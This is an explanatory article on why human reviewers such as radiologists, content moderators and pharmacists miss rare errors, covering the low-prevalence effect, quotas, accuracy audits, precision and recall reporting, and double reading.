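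A quota leaves a reviewer's expertise intact but takes away much of their control over pace, and it can mean that breaks reduce the time available for each item. Suppose a reviewer must clear 480 items in an eight-hour shift, or one a minute. Three 20-minute breaks would cut the time per item to 52.5 seconds, so the reviewer has to choose between resting and checking properly. An employer could avoid this by setting the quota per hour of reviewing, excluding breaks, but a reviewer who spent five minutes on one difficult item would still have to make up the time on the others.

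## Why are rare errors easier to miss?

Even a rested reviewer with unlimited time tends to miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated it in 2005 with an artificial baggage-screening task, in which volunteers looked for a target in each image for as long as they wanted. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025).

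Detection depends on how rare each kind of target is, as well as on how often targets appear overall. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players of a baggage-screening game with 78 banned items found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The rarest items may also have been less familiar. Still, a pharmacist who reliably catches the wrong strength of a common drug may be much more likely to miss a mistake that comes up once in a career.

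Rarity doesn't increase misses in every task. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses for rare lesions, even among novices, possibly because the search was fairly easy. In some easy searches, people see the target but press "absent" out of habit. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) notes that letting people correct their last answer removes the effect of rarity in simple searches but not in harder ones.

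### The same cancers in two settings

In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) tested whether rarity affects specialists at work. Over nine months, they slipped 100 mammograms, 50 with cancer and 50 without, into the ordinary workload of 14 radiologists at an American hospital. Cancer remained rare, at about 1% of cases. Nine months later, six of them read all 100 in a laboratory session of about three hours, knowing it was a study.

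| | Ordinary work, about 1% with cancer | Laboratory, 50% with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy mammograms flagged | 20% | 27% |

The difference in misses is unlikely to be due to chance, though the difference in false alarms could be. The radiologists missed 15 cancers in ordinary work. All six laboratory readers found the same seven of these, and each of the other eight was found by at least one reader, so all 15 were visible.

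The settings differed in more than how rare cancer was. A false alarm in the laboratory had no consequences for patients, because nobody would call a woman back for tests, and that alone could make radiologists more willing to flag a case. Evans and colleagues reasonably argue that radiologists should have been more motivated with apparently real patients, but people may also search harder when they know that someone is scoring them. A cleaner test would be hard to run, since radiologists would notice at once if half their ordinary patients had cancer.

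A stricter decision threshold doesn't fully explain the extra misses either. Under the bell-curve assumptions used for the English and Norwegian screening data, a threshold change that cut false alarms from 27% to 20% would raise misses from 12% to about 17%, well short of the observed 30%. The 20% figure comes from only 50 mammograms. A true false-alarm rate near 10% would account for the remaining misses, but it is barely consistent with that sample. Radiologists may also have ended their searches sooner in the clinic.

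### Stopping sooner and demanding more

*Avoiding potential pitfalls in visual search and eye-movement experiments* describes the multiple-decision model, which Wolfe and Van Wert proposed in 2010. The model treats a search as a series of yes-or-no decisions. A reviewer looks at the part of the image that most resembles a target and decides whether it is one. If so, the reviewer flags the image. If not, the reviewer either looks at the next likely spot or gives up and passes the image. When targets are rare, the reviewer demands more evidence before saying yes and gives up sooner, but their ability to tell a target from a harmless object stays the same. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues propose the same two changes to explain how English mammography experts' decisions shifted during a session.

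An invented example shows how much the threshold for flagging items can, by itself, affect the number of errors missed. Suppose a reviewer checks 10,000 items, of which 100 are faulty, gives each a suspicion score, and flags everything above a threshold. Sound items average 30 points and faulty ones 60, and the scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10.

| Threshold | Faults caught | Sound items flagged | Wrong decisions in total |
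|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 93 | 661 | 668 |
| 50 | 84 | 225 | 241 |
| 55 | 69 | 61 | 92 |
| 60 | 50 | 13 | 63 |

Moving the threshold from 45 to 55 cuts the detection rate from 93% to 69%, about the same fall as in the 2005 experiment, even though every item's score stays the same. If the reviewer also stopped early and so never looked at the relevant part of one faulty item in ten, detection would drop from 69% to about 62%.

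The last column suggests why people become stricter. A reviewer who wants to make as few wrong decisions as possible should set the threshold at

45 + 3.3 × ln(s)

where s is the number of sound items for each faulty one and ln is the natural logarithm. This gives 45 when half the items are faulty and about 60 when 1% are. So the reviewer who makes the fewest mistakes overall misses half the faults. That is sensible only if a miss does no more harm than a false alarm. If a miss does k times as much harm, s/k replaces s in the formula, and with 1% of items faulty the threshold should stay at 45 if a miss is 99 times as bad.

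The formula also implies that when faults become rarer, the number missed falls by a smaller factor. If prevalence fell from 10% to 1% and the reviewer kept minimising mistakes, the detection rate would fall from 78% to 49%. Faults would be ten times rarer, but the number missed would drop only a little over fourfold, from about 220 per 10,000 items to about 50. This could affect people who already approve nearly all of an AI agent's actions as the agent improves.

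Real reviewers raise their thresholds for reporting a target when targets are rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared searches in which targets were rare, usually appearing in 2% to 5% of images, with searches in which about half the images contained one. Thresholds averaged 1.8 standard deviations higher when targets were rare, a very large effect, but the ability to tell targets from other objects did not reliably change. Professionals and novices did not differ significantly. Smaller studies tended to report bigger shifts, and fewer than half of the eligible comparisons had usable data, so the true average may well be lower. But it would take very many unpublished contrary results to reverse the finding.

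Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tracked the eyes of 32 students searching for rare letters. Under ordinary conditions, the students missed 32% of the targets and had never looked directly at more than half of the ones they missed. But stopping too soon can't explain every miss. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect*, found the low-prevalence effect even when people continuously monitored a changing display, where there is no separate image to give up on.

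### When rarity makes people flag more

*Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) found the opposite tendency. The researchers showed 21 students 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. After 200 dots, they made blue dots rarer for some of the students, who then began to call dots blue that they had earlier said were not. In further studies, this happened even when the researchers warned participants that blue dots would become rarer, told them to be consistent or paid them to be.

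The same thing happened with more complicated judgments. When threatening faces became rare, participants began to see neutral faces as threatening. In the study closest to a moderator's job, participants acted as an ethics board and judged 240 research proposals. As clearly unethical proposals became rare, they rejected more of the ambiguous ones. Levari and colleagues call this prevalence-induced concept change.

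One difference from the search experiments is feedback. Caruso and colleagues describe a 2021 study of simple judgments, like those about the dots, in which people widened the category when they got no feedback but narrowed it when they were told after each decision whether they were right. When targets are rare, feedback usually confirms that the person was right to say no, which reinforces the expectation that there is nothing to find. Without feedback, someone who keeps saying no may start to doubt their idea of what a target looks like.

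Later experiments mostly support this, though the widening of the category is weaker. *How one block of trials influences the next*, Wolfe's large online study from 2022, had people judge images of skin lesions. According to Caruso and colleagues, feedback determined whether people became stricter or slightly more lenient about what counted as a target. In a 2024 study of road hazards and a 2025 study of cancerous blood cells, rarity made people stricter only if they got feedback. Without feedback, they did not reliably widen the category. The blood-cell study found this in both experts and novices.

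Feedback can't fully explain this, because radiologists seldom learn straight away whether they were right, yet they missed more cancers in the clinic. In the combined analysis, feedback after every decision increased the shift in threshold by about one standard deviation. The average shift was 1.8 standard deviations, so people without feedback must also have become stricter, by very roughly 0.8 standard deviations or more.

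The kind of judgment probably matters too. In a search, a person can miss a hidden target by failing to look at it. A dot or a research proposal is in plain view, and the person has to decide whether it belongs in a category. Albrecht and Spektor (2025), in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, describe a theory that people judge each item partly by how it ranks among others they have seen recently. Once the worst proposals disappear, a doubtful one ranks among the worst left. But Albrecht and Spektor point out that the theory doesn't explain why, in studies, people's judgments of women's body size shifted while their judgments of men's did not.

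Recent experience can also leave people expecting more targets than there are. In *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* (2026), people tested with two targets raised more false alarms if they had trained with six than if they had trained with two. Levari's participants had likewise seen many clear cases before these became scarce, whereas a mammography radiologist has always worked with cancer being rare.

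So a pharmacist looking for the occasional wrong tablet will probably miss a larger share of errors when they are rarer. A moderator who decides whether posts are harassment, and who gets little feedback and sees fewer serious cases than before, may instead start removing milder posts. The same moderator could do both in one shift, overlooking a weapon that appears for two seconds in a long video and then removing a rude joke. These predictions go beyond the evidence, since the studies in the combined analysis all involve searching images. Still, an employer should not treat a steady number of removals as proof that violations are as common as they were.

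### Bursts of practice and added targets

In 2007 Wolfe and colleagues tried several ways to reduce the prevalence effect. Pairing up searchers and forcing people to respond more slowly both failed, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. Only bursts of practice with many targets and immediate feedback worked. Chen and Howe report that people searched 1,000 baggage images, 2% of which contained a target, without feedback. Researchers interrupted this search with ten blocks of 40 images, half of which contained a target, and told people after each image whether they were right.

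With the practice bursts, people missed rare targets no more often than common ones. But they also raised more false alarms, and their ability to tell targets from other objects stayed about the same. In later tests, the bursts also improved that ability in newly trained airport screeners and in specialists who look for cervical cancer. But the benefit fades within a few dozen images, and practice took up 400 of every 1,400 images in the original design, which would be a lot of reviewing time for most employers.

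Becker and colleagues compared a burst with the same number of extra images spread through the work. They gave feedback only on the extra images, all of which contained a target. Among 102 students searching for a letter, both methods raised detection without measurably increasing false alarms. In a later experiment with 81 students, adding seeded targets raised detection of the ordinary ones from 68.7% to 74.4%. Detection rose even among students who received no feedback on the seeded targets, which suggests that seeding works mainly by making targets seem more common.

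The benefit depended on what the researchers seeded. In one experiment, students searched for the letters T and O. When all the seeds were the same letter, students got better at detecting that letter but not the other. In the eye-tracking experiment, students looked first at shapes resembling the letter they saw more often in the seeds, which may explain the difference. An employer who seeds only familiar faults might therefore raise reviewers' scores without helping them catch unfamiliar ones.

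The experiments also used far more seeds than most workplaces could. In the 81-student experiment, seeds made up a quarter of the images and raised the share with a target from 20% to 40%. At the airport described earlier, threat image projection added fake threats to only about 2.9% of bags, and these experiments don't show that so few seeds would improve detection much.

Chen and Howe got a less encouraging result with harder images. They tested whether a breast screening programme could drop its second reader if it showed the remaining reader many fake cancers. Volunteers searched for blurry discs that resembled tumours, and the fakes raised prevalence from 4% to 44%. Compared with double reading, this method probably caught more targets, but false alarms nearly tripled, to about 20%. The volunteers did not get better at telling targets from background, and Chen and Howe advised against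 a clinical trial.

The two results are compatible. A letter T is easy to recognise once someone looks at it, so becoming more suspicious adds few false alarms. But a faint tumour can resemble healthy tissue, and a more suspicious reader will flag both. Seeds should therefore help most when reviewers overlook obvious faults, such as the wrong tablet in a bottle, and will cause more false alarms when faults are ambiguous.

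Misleading feedback can also make people more willing to flag possible errors. Caruso and colleagues describe an experiment by Kunar and colleagues in which exaggerated reports of missed cancers made people flag so readily that the usual effect of rarity reversed. An employer would have to keep deceiving reviewers to use this method, and would get more false alarms.

Another method avoids the yes-or-no decision. In *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy*, people picked the object in each image that most resembled a target, whether or not they thought a target was present. This greatly reduced the low-prevalence effect, but it means people pick an object even in images with no target. Becker and colleagues report that when other researchers added a second step, asking people whether the chosen object was a target, the effect came back.

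## What do quotas and accuracy targets do to reviewers' decisions?

Volunteers in a search experiment can usually take as long as they like over an image, and they face few consequences if they are wrong. Many content moderators must review a set number of posts in a shift, and some can lose their jobs if auditors disagree with them too often. These quotas and audits give moderators reasons to keep or remove a post other than whether it breaks the rules.

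### Fifteen hundred posts in eight hours

Chatterjee, Gupta and Thomas (2025), in *To let content be or not be*, interviewed 16 commercial content moderators in India about how they make decisions. The moderators routinely had about 1,500 items to review in an eight-hour shift, or 15 to 20 seconds each, according to the University of Queensland's *Judgement call* (2025). Employers also expected at least 95% accuracy.

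*Hard labour conditions of online moderators* (2025), an article for general readers, describes what moderators do when time runs short. One woman, who moderated audio for an Indian platform, avoided de-ranking, which makes a post less visible without removing it. De-ranking took four steps in her software, while removing a post or ending a live stream took two. She skipped posts that needed de-ranking, so impersonations, for example, often stayed up until another moderator dealt with them. Moderators on some other platforms were more likely to remove such posts. Time pressure therefore left some posts too visible and led to others being removed unnecessarily.

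Moderators also followed software too closely. Automated tools highlight words that might break the rules, and a person is supposed to judge whether a word is, say, part of a joke. One moderator's supervisor told her to leave no highlighted words on a profile, and the researchers watched her delete them without looking at the context. Looking would have taken extra time, because the software that fills the queue often separates a post from the conversation around it. A moderator who deletes every highlighted word repeats all of the software's false alarms, so the platform gains very little from her review.

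With experience, moderators reduced the long guidelines to a short list of clear violations that they could remember. This probably works well for common violations but is riskier for unusual ones, which people already tend to miss, because a moderator with 15 seconds may not recall a rule that is not on the list. Blackwell (2025), in *Content Moderation Futures*, notes that moderators have to memorise complex policies that their employers frequently revise.

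The interviews are good evidence of how mistakes happen, but not of how often. Nobody re-reviewed these moderators' decisions to find their detection rate, and 16 people are too few to represent the industry. The pace probably causes misses, as it did when radiologists read CT scans at double speed, but the effect in moderation could be much larger or smaller.

### Fifty-five decisions out of 1,500

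An accuracy target requires someone to decide which decisions were correct. *The Trauma Floor* (Newton, 2019) describes how this worked at a site in Phoenix where the contractor Cognizant moderated posts for Facebook. A moderator there made about 1,500 decisions a week, roughly what the Indian moderators were given in a day. Facebook randomly selected 50 or 60 of the Phoenix moderator's decisions, and a Cognizant auditor decided each one again. If the two agreed, the decision counted as correct. A moderator who rightly removed a post but gave the wrong reason lost a point. Facebook employees then checked some of the auditor's decisions.

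Facebook's accuracy target was 95%, and moderators who fell below it risked losing their jobs. The Cognizant site as a whole usually scored in the high 80s or low 90s. According to Creative Loafing Tampa Bay, another Cognizant site in Florida had a target of 98% and scored 92%.

So few audited decisions are a poor measure of one person's accuracy in a given week. Newton does not say what period a score covered, but suppose it covered a week and 55 audited decisions. A moderator who agreed with auditors 97% of the time in the long run would still miss the 95% target in almost a quarter of weeks by chance. One who agreed 92% of the time would meet it in about one week in six. Averaging over two or three months would be much fairer, but it would take longer to identify someone who had stopped paying attention.

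Moderators had good reason to learn what auditors wanted. A moderator whom Newton calls Miguel said that "accuracy is only judged by agreement", so if he and the auditor both allowed an obvious sale of heroin, the system would record a correct decision. Moderators could appeal lost points, and they had good reason to appeal every one, because in the short term an error was whatever the auditor said it was. One auditor said that moderators had waited by his car to threaten him over his rulings, and he began bringing a gun to work.

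Predicting the auditor's decision can be useful. Facebook wanted thousands of people to apply the same rules in the same way, and a moderator who has learned how auditors read a vague rule will be more consistent. It becomes a problem when the auditors are wrong or the guidance is out of date. Managers in Phoenix sometimes posted conflicting instructions during breaking news. Six current and former employees told Newton they had made mistakes after seeing an old post at the top of their feed, and an auditor who had read the same post would have agreed with their decisions.

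Newton's account relies mainly on a dozen current and former employees, most of whom appear under pseudonyms. Facebook said that their stories did not reflect the everyday experience of most of its contractors. Five workers who had volunteered to speak to Newton said, with their boss beside them, that they felt safe and supported. The scoring rules are less open to doubt than the descriptions of the atmosphere, because they don't depend on how anyone felt.

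Miguel had no official quota, but managers monitored how many posts he reviewed, up to 400 a day, and asked him to explain when the number dropped into the 200s. That counts as a quota here because his employer judged him by his throughput. A Washington Post article carried by HeraldNet reports that Facebook told its contractors not to pressure moderators to meet quotas, but moderators said that having their accuracy constantly measured put them under just as much pressure.

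Automated systems now do much of this work. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026) write in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, a theoretical paper from Meta, that these systems decide essentially every item within their scope unless the law requires a person to decide. People have moved from deciding cases to checking samples of the systems' decisions. These reviewers share a rulebook, training and tools with the systems they check, so Miguel's objection applies to them too.

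### How to score 98% without reading anything

If 2% of posts break the rules, a moderator who passes every post is right 98% of the time. The table uses invented numbers to compare this moderator with two others who do the job properly. Each reviews 1,500 posts, of which 30 break the rules, and the auditor never makes a mistake.

| | Violating posts removed (of 30) | Sound posts removed (of 1,470) | Accuracy |
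|---|---|---|---|
| Passes everything | 0 | 0 | 98.0% |
| Catches 80%, wrongly removes 4% | 24 | 59 | 95.7% |
| Catches 90%, wrongly removes 6% | 27 | 88 | 93.9% |

If only 2% of posts broke the rules, a moderator who approved everything without reading it would score 98% and meet a 95% accuracy target, while the moderator who caught the most violations would miss it. A manager would soon notice somebody who never removed a post. Queues also contain posts that users or software have already flagged, so more than 2% may break the rules. However, one manager in Phoenix told Newton that most of what his team reviewed was very mild. If a fifth of the queue broke the rules, approving everything would score only 80%.

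A more realistic danger is that moderators leave doubtful posts up. Suppose a moderator thinks a post has a 30% chance of being a real threat and a 70% chance of being a bad joke. Leaving it up gives the moderator a 70% chance of agreeing with a competent auditor. If missing a real threat does ten times as much harm as removing a joke, the post should come down, but removing it would lower the moderator's expected accuracy score. The score treats the two mistakes as equally bad, so it rewards the same threshold that makes people miss half the faults in the earlier example with 1% prevalence.

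An employer could correct for this by deducting more points for a missed threat than for a wrongly removed joke. It could also score the two kinds of mistake separately, as researchers have recommended for platforms as a whole.

### Two numbers instead of one

Wei, Zufall and Jia, in *Operationalizing Content Moderation “Accuracy” in the Digital Services Act* (2024), show that a filter can have high accuracy and still miss most toxic comments. They tested a simple filter, which removed any comment containing one of ten keywords, on about 1.7 million comments from news sites, 5.9% of which were toxic. The filter was nearly 95% accurate but removed only a third of the toxic comments. A filter that removed nothing would have been 94.1% accurate, only about half a percentage point lower.

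They argue that platforms should instead report precision, the share of removed posts that broke the rules, and recall, another name for the detection rate. The keyword filter had 58% precision and 33% recall. In the table above, the moderator with 95.7% accuracy has 80% recall but 29% precision, because 59 of the 83 removals were mistakes.

The argument is partly legal. Wrongly removing content interferes with someone's freedom of expression, while missing illegal hate speech fails to protect people from discrimination. European law protects both rights. A platform can usually trade one for the other by moving its decision threshold, and a regulator who sees only an overall accuracy figure can't tell which one the platform is sacrificing.

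Estimating precision takes little work, because a platform only has to recheck a sample of the posts it removed. Estimating recall also requires searching the posts it left up. If 1 in 1,000 of those posts breaks the rules, a random sample would need about 96,000 posts to estimate that rate to within 20% of its true value with 95% confidence. At 1,500 posts a shift, one estimate would take 64 shifts, and more if the auditors work more carefully than the moderators. Wei and colleagues found that a weighted sample, with software sorting the posts by how suspicious they look, could save up to half the work. People still label every sampled post, so a bad sorting program makes the estimate less efficient but does not bias it.

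### One removal in ten

Meta has published estimates of its precision since late 2025. In Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), precision was above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram, so roughly one removal in ten was a mistake. Particle.news' *Meta Reports 90%+ Drop in Enforcement Mistakes* puts wrongful removals that quarter at more than 36.5 million on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram. By mid-2026, precision averaged about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

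Meta also says that it removed less than 0.1% of all content by mistake. That figure is small mainly because Meta leaves up almost all of the hundreds of billions of items people post. The one-in-ten figure is probably more relevant to a user whose post was removed.

Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that people recheck samples of removed content against the company's policies. Sometimes two people check the same item, and a third decides if they disagree. The result covers both software and human reviewers, so an employer can't use it to work out how accurate the human reviewers were.

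Even when decisions are rechecked, the standard for a correct decision can change. Meta estimates prevalence by having people label samples of content. On Instagram, its estimate for nudity and sexual activity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes this apparent rise to better training for the reviewers who label the samples and changes to how they work. If so, these changes raised measured prevalence by about half. Retraining the people who set the standard could easily change a moderator's accuracy score too, even if the moderator did nothing differently.

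Precision figures also need to be read alongside the number of removals. In January 2025, Meta stopped proactively searching for all but the most serious violations, partly to make fewer mistakes. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reports that spam removals on Facebook halved, from 730 million at the end of 2024 to 366 million at the start of 2025, and that removals for hateful content fell to their lowest since 2018. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) notes that users appealed less often and that Meta restored fewer posts. A platform that removes less will wrongly remove less, even if nobody's judgment has improved. Without an estimate of recall, it is hard to tell how much of the drop in mistakes came from better decisions.

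Appeals provide some outside evidence, but not an error rate, since appealed decisions are not typical. Agarwal and colleagues show that a platform can still use reversals to set a minimum. If it reverses a removal on the original evidence and under the same rules, the removal was a mistake by its own standard, so

share of removals that were wrong ≥ (1 − e) × reversals ÷ removals

where e is the share of reversals that don't really admit an error, such as a post restored as a goodwill gesture. In their example, a platform aims to get no more than 3% of its removals wrong, makes a million removals and reverses 47,000 of them. Since 4.7% is above 3%, it has missed its target unless more than 36% of the reversals were not genuine. The platform doesn't need to know who appeals or why. But a low number of reversals shows nothing, because the users who were wronged may just have given up. The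 same reasoning works for posts that a moderator left up and the platform later removed after a user's report, which give a minimum number of misses.

Users in the EU can also take a dispute to an independent body. eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* reports that such bodies reviewed more than 1,800 cases involving major platforms and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of those they resolved. People brought only the cases they cared about, so this figure is not the error rate for all platform decisions. Appeals Centre Europe, one of these bodies, accepts complaints about harmful posts left up as well as about removals, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026), so its cases can include harmful posts that the platform missed.

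The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, requires platforms to publish the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation, as the European Commission explains. The requirement doesn't cover decisions by people, and the Act doesn't define "accuracy". Agarwal and colleagues point out that if a platform defined accuracy by the outcome of complaints, comparing its accuracy with its successful appeals would be circular.

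TikTok's report for the second half of 2025 shows why the definition of accuracy matters. According to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*, software handled 93.8% of violating content before any person looked at it, and TikTok later confirmed 97.6% of those decisions as accurate. If both percentages apply to the 112 million removals in the article's headline, about 2.5 million automated removals were wrong. The 97.6% figure resembles precision, so it doesn't measure how much harmful content TikTok failed to remove.

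Reports for that half-year were the first to use a common EU format. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examined those from the eight largest social media platforms and found problems with consistency and completeness in all of them. YouTube reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million people. Earlier studies it cites found that Facebook, Instagram and X reported heavy use of fully automated moderation, while the same companies' entries in an EU database described decisions that were not fully automated. So it can be unclear whether a published error rate describes software, people or both.

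### Graphic posts and borderline ones

What content moderators have to look at may also affect their decisions. Several moderators told Newton they had symptoms of trauma, and one said he used marijuana at work almost every day. When a trainee had a panic attack after watching a murder, a counsellor reassured her that on the job she could pause or mute videos. That is sensible advice for her health, but a moderator who mutes a video can't hear a threat in it. Employers could provide transcripts so that moderators can protect themselves and still do a full check.

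Repeated exposure to conspiracy theories may also change moderators' beliefs. After the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, moderators in Phoenix saw many posts claiming it was staged, and some began to believe them. One auditor there argued that the Earth was flat. A moderator who believes a conspiracy theory may be less likely to remove posts about it, and an auditor who also believes it would mark the decision as correct. Newton's interviews don't show whether, or how often, this affected decisions.

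Milder posts can be harder to judge than graphic ones. TaskUs, which provides moderators to platforms, reports that some of its moderators prefer graphic content because it is easier to classify. They worry more about rushing through milder posts that need some interpretation, which the company says can lower their accuracy scores. A single quota for all content therefore leaves too little time for insults and veiled threats, and an employer who allows extra time only for graphic material may be giving it to the wrong queue. Moderators who see graphic material still need time to recover.

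### Timing the pharmacist

Pharmacy chains also measured speed. CVS, one of the largest in America, tracked how quickly its pharmacists got medicines to customers, according to Consumerist's *Pharmacists Will Hand Over Drug Combinations That Could Kill You* (2016). In a 2012 survey, nearly two-thirds of pharmacists worked for pharmacies that tracked how long each prescription took to fill, and a quarter worked for companies that guaranteed short waits. One pharmacist said she typically filled 200 prescriptions in a nine-hour shift, or one every 2.7 minutes. In her previous job, she and a colleague had filled 600 in ten hours, or two minutes of one pharmacist's time per prescription.

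The Chicago Tribune tested whether pharmacies would catch dangerous drug combinations, using several pairs of drugs. CJR's *How The Chicago Tribune used ‘rock-solid science’ to shake up pharmacies* (2017) reports that a doctor wrote the prescriptions and 15 reporters took them to 255 pharmacies, of which 52% gave no adequate warning. A pharmacy passed if the pharmacist mentioned the danger or tried to reach the doctor. In one case, described by Roe, Long and King (2016) in *Pharmacies miss half of dangerous drug combinations*, a CVS sold a reporter the antibiotic clarithromycin and the cholesterol drug simvastatin within minutes and without a warning. Together they can cause severe muscle breakdown, kidney failure and death.

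This test used seeded errors in ordinary working conditions, which is rare and valuable. It can't distinguish pharmacists who missed the interaction from those who noticed it and said nothing, and it didn't measure false alarms. Ray Long, one of the reporters, said in NPR Illinois' *Many Pharmacists Fail To Warn Of Toxic Drug Interactions* (2016) that pharmacists get so many computer alerts that they become immune to them. Pharmacists mostly blamed a lack of time.

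The results by type of pharmacy don't fit a simple story about quotas.

| | Share that gave no warning |
|---|---|
| Independent pharmacies | 72% (23 of 32) |
| CVS | 63% |
| Target, Kmart and Costco | about 60% |
| Walmart and Jewel-Osco | 43% |
| Mariano's | 37% |
| Walgreens | 30% |

Independent pharmacies did worst, even though they had no chain head office timing them. (Consumerist counts the 32 independents among 223 pharmacies tested, but the totals match CJR's only if the 223 were all chain pharmacies and the independents were extra, which would mean the chains failed 49% of the time.) Walgreens did best, although California's legislature later named it among the chains with quotas, in that case for enrolling customers in automatic refills. Good software and training may explain more of the variation than speed targets do. CVS might also have done better without its timers, but testing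 that would require comparing similar CVS pharmacies with and without them.

The problem was not new in 2016. Picayune Item's *Don’t rely on pharmacies to catch drug interactions, part 1* describes a 1996 test by U.S. News & World Report in seven cities, in which well over half of pharmacies gave no warning. After the Tribune's test, CVS, Walgreens and Walmart promised changes, including extra training for 123,000 pharmacists and technicians. Reporters could check whether those changes worked by going back with the same prescriptions.

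### California's ban

In 2021 California banned quotas at large pharmacy chains. *Senate Bill No. 362* (2021) defines a quota as a fixed number or formula that a chain uses to measure or evaluate how many times an individual pharmacist or technician performs a task. The definition covers prescriptions filled, services provided, programmes offered and revenue. Chains may still measure a whole pharmacy's revenue, and may evaluate pharmacists' competence if they don't use quotas to do it. According to JD Supra, the law took effect in January 2022 and applies to owners of at least 75 pharmacies in the state. A later law increased the penalties for chains that repeatedly break pharmacy rules, according to Quarles' *California Enacts Sweeping Pharmacy Bill Extending Board Sunset*.

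The legislature's evidence was mostly pharmacists' opinions. In one survey, 83% said that performance metrics contributed to dispensing errors, and in another about 85% said that their workload was too high. Pharmacists are well placed to know when they are hurrying, but a metric can contribute to some errors without changing the total much.

The legislature also said that pharmacists can find and correct 89% of prescription errors when they talk to the customer about a medicine, and that timed metrics discourage these conversations. This may be the most convincing part of its case, because a pharmacist who opens the bag and explains what the tablets are for gets another chance to notice that they are the wrong ones. The conversation is easy to skip under time pressure, and a count of prescriptions filled does not record whether it happened.

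Banning quotas doesn't reduce the number of prescriptions or add staff, so a pharmacist with 200 prescriptions to fill and a queue at the counter still has to hurry. The law could therefore reduce stress and unfair dismissals without much effect on errors.

California has since made pharmacies report their errors. The reports could eventually show which chains make more errors, but they began after the quota ban, so there is no earlier rate to compare them with. A rise in reported errors could also just mean more honest reporting. Repeating tests like the Tribune's in California and in a neighbouring state without a quota ban would show much more clearly whether the ban affects errors.

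### Why employers count

Employers have good reasons to care about throughput. Patients are waiting for their medicines, and harmful posts keep spreading until someone reviews them. Speed also saves money. At the $15 an hour that moderators in Phoenix earned, each decision costs about 40 cents in wages at 300 decisions a day, and would cost 8 cents at 1,500.

A faster reviewer can catch more violations in total while missing a larger share of them. Suppose a queue contains more posts than the staff can review, and 2% of them break the rules. A moderator who spends 40 seconds on each post reviews 720 in eight hours and, with a detection rate of 90%, catches 13 violations. One who spends 20 seconds reviews 1,440 and catches 20, even if the detection rate drops to 70%. These numbers are invented, and the faster moderator may also remove more posts by mistake. The argument applies only if posts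 stay up while they wait for review. In a pharmacy, patients don't get their medicine until someone has checked it, so faster checking shortens their wait, but every extra missed error can reach a patient.

Counting also helps managers share work fairly. If one moderator clears half as many posts as everyone else, the others have to make up the difference, and the manager should find out why. That moderator may have been given the long videos. The Indian moderators protected their counts by doing the quick posts first and leaving the complex ones.

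Chatterjee and colleagues suggest separate queues for different kinds of violation and a similar number of steps for each kind of action, so that the right decision takes no longer than the wrong one. Employers could also stop moderators from choosing their posts and set expected times by type of content. These changes still wouldn't let reviewers spend five minutes on a difficult case, as the mammography experts could. Employers would have to use throughput to plan staffing and not to judge individuals. California's ban seems to allow this because it applies to counts of what one person does, so a pharmacy chain can presumably still add up a pharmacy's prescriptions to work out how many pharmacists it needs.

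## Do second checks and machine pre-screening recover what one reviewer misses?

An employer who can't give reviewers more time can have a second person check the same items, or use software to pick out the ones that need a closer look. Breast screening programmes have tried both on a large scale. A second reader finds cancers that the first one missed, but many fewer than they would if the two readers' mistakes were unrelated, because people tend to miss the same things.

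### Two reviewers, one blind spot

If two reviewers each catch 80% of faults and miss them independently, then out of every 100 faults the second reviewer catches 16 of the 20 that the first missed. Together they catch 96%.

Suppose two reviewers each catch 80 of every 100 faults, but 10 of the 100 are invisible to both, perhaps because the photograph doesn't show them. Each reviewer then misses 10 of the 90 visible faults, or one in nine. If they miss visible faults independently, together they miss about one of them (90 × 1/9 × 1/9) plus the 10 invisible ones, and catch about 89%. A third reviewer would catch only about one more fault per hundred.

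The most obvious reason two reviewers miss the same error is that they have the same information, as when two pharmacists look at the same blurred picture. They may also have the same gaps in training, and two people who never learned that a pair of drugs interact will both approve the prescription. Some problems, such as a faint tumour, are harder for everyone to spot. And a second reviewer who can see the first verdict may go along with it.

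A second reviewer also adds false alarms. In the earlier example of 10,000 items, one reviewer flagged 198 sound ones. If two such reviewers check every item, a flag from either one counts, and their false alarms are unrelated, the number rises to about 392.

### A hundred thousand mammograms, read twice

Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, studied 99,013 Dutch mammograms that two radiologists read without seeing each other's verdicts. Either could have a woman recalled. The first reader found 616 cancers and the second found another 82. Queries from the staff who took the images led to six more, and another 162 came to light between screenings (interval cancers).

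The second reader found 82 (33%) of the 250 cancers the first reader missed. The first reader had found 71% of all the cancers, so an equally good second reader whose misses were unrelated to the first's would have found about 178 of the 250.

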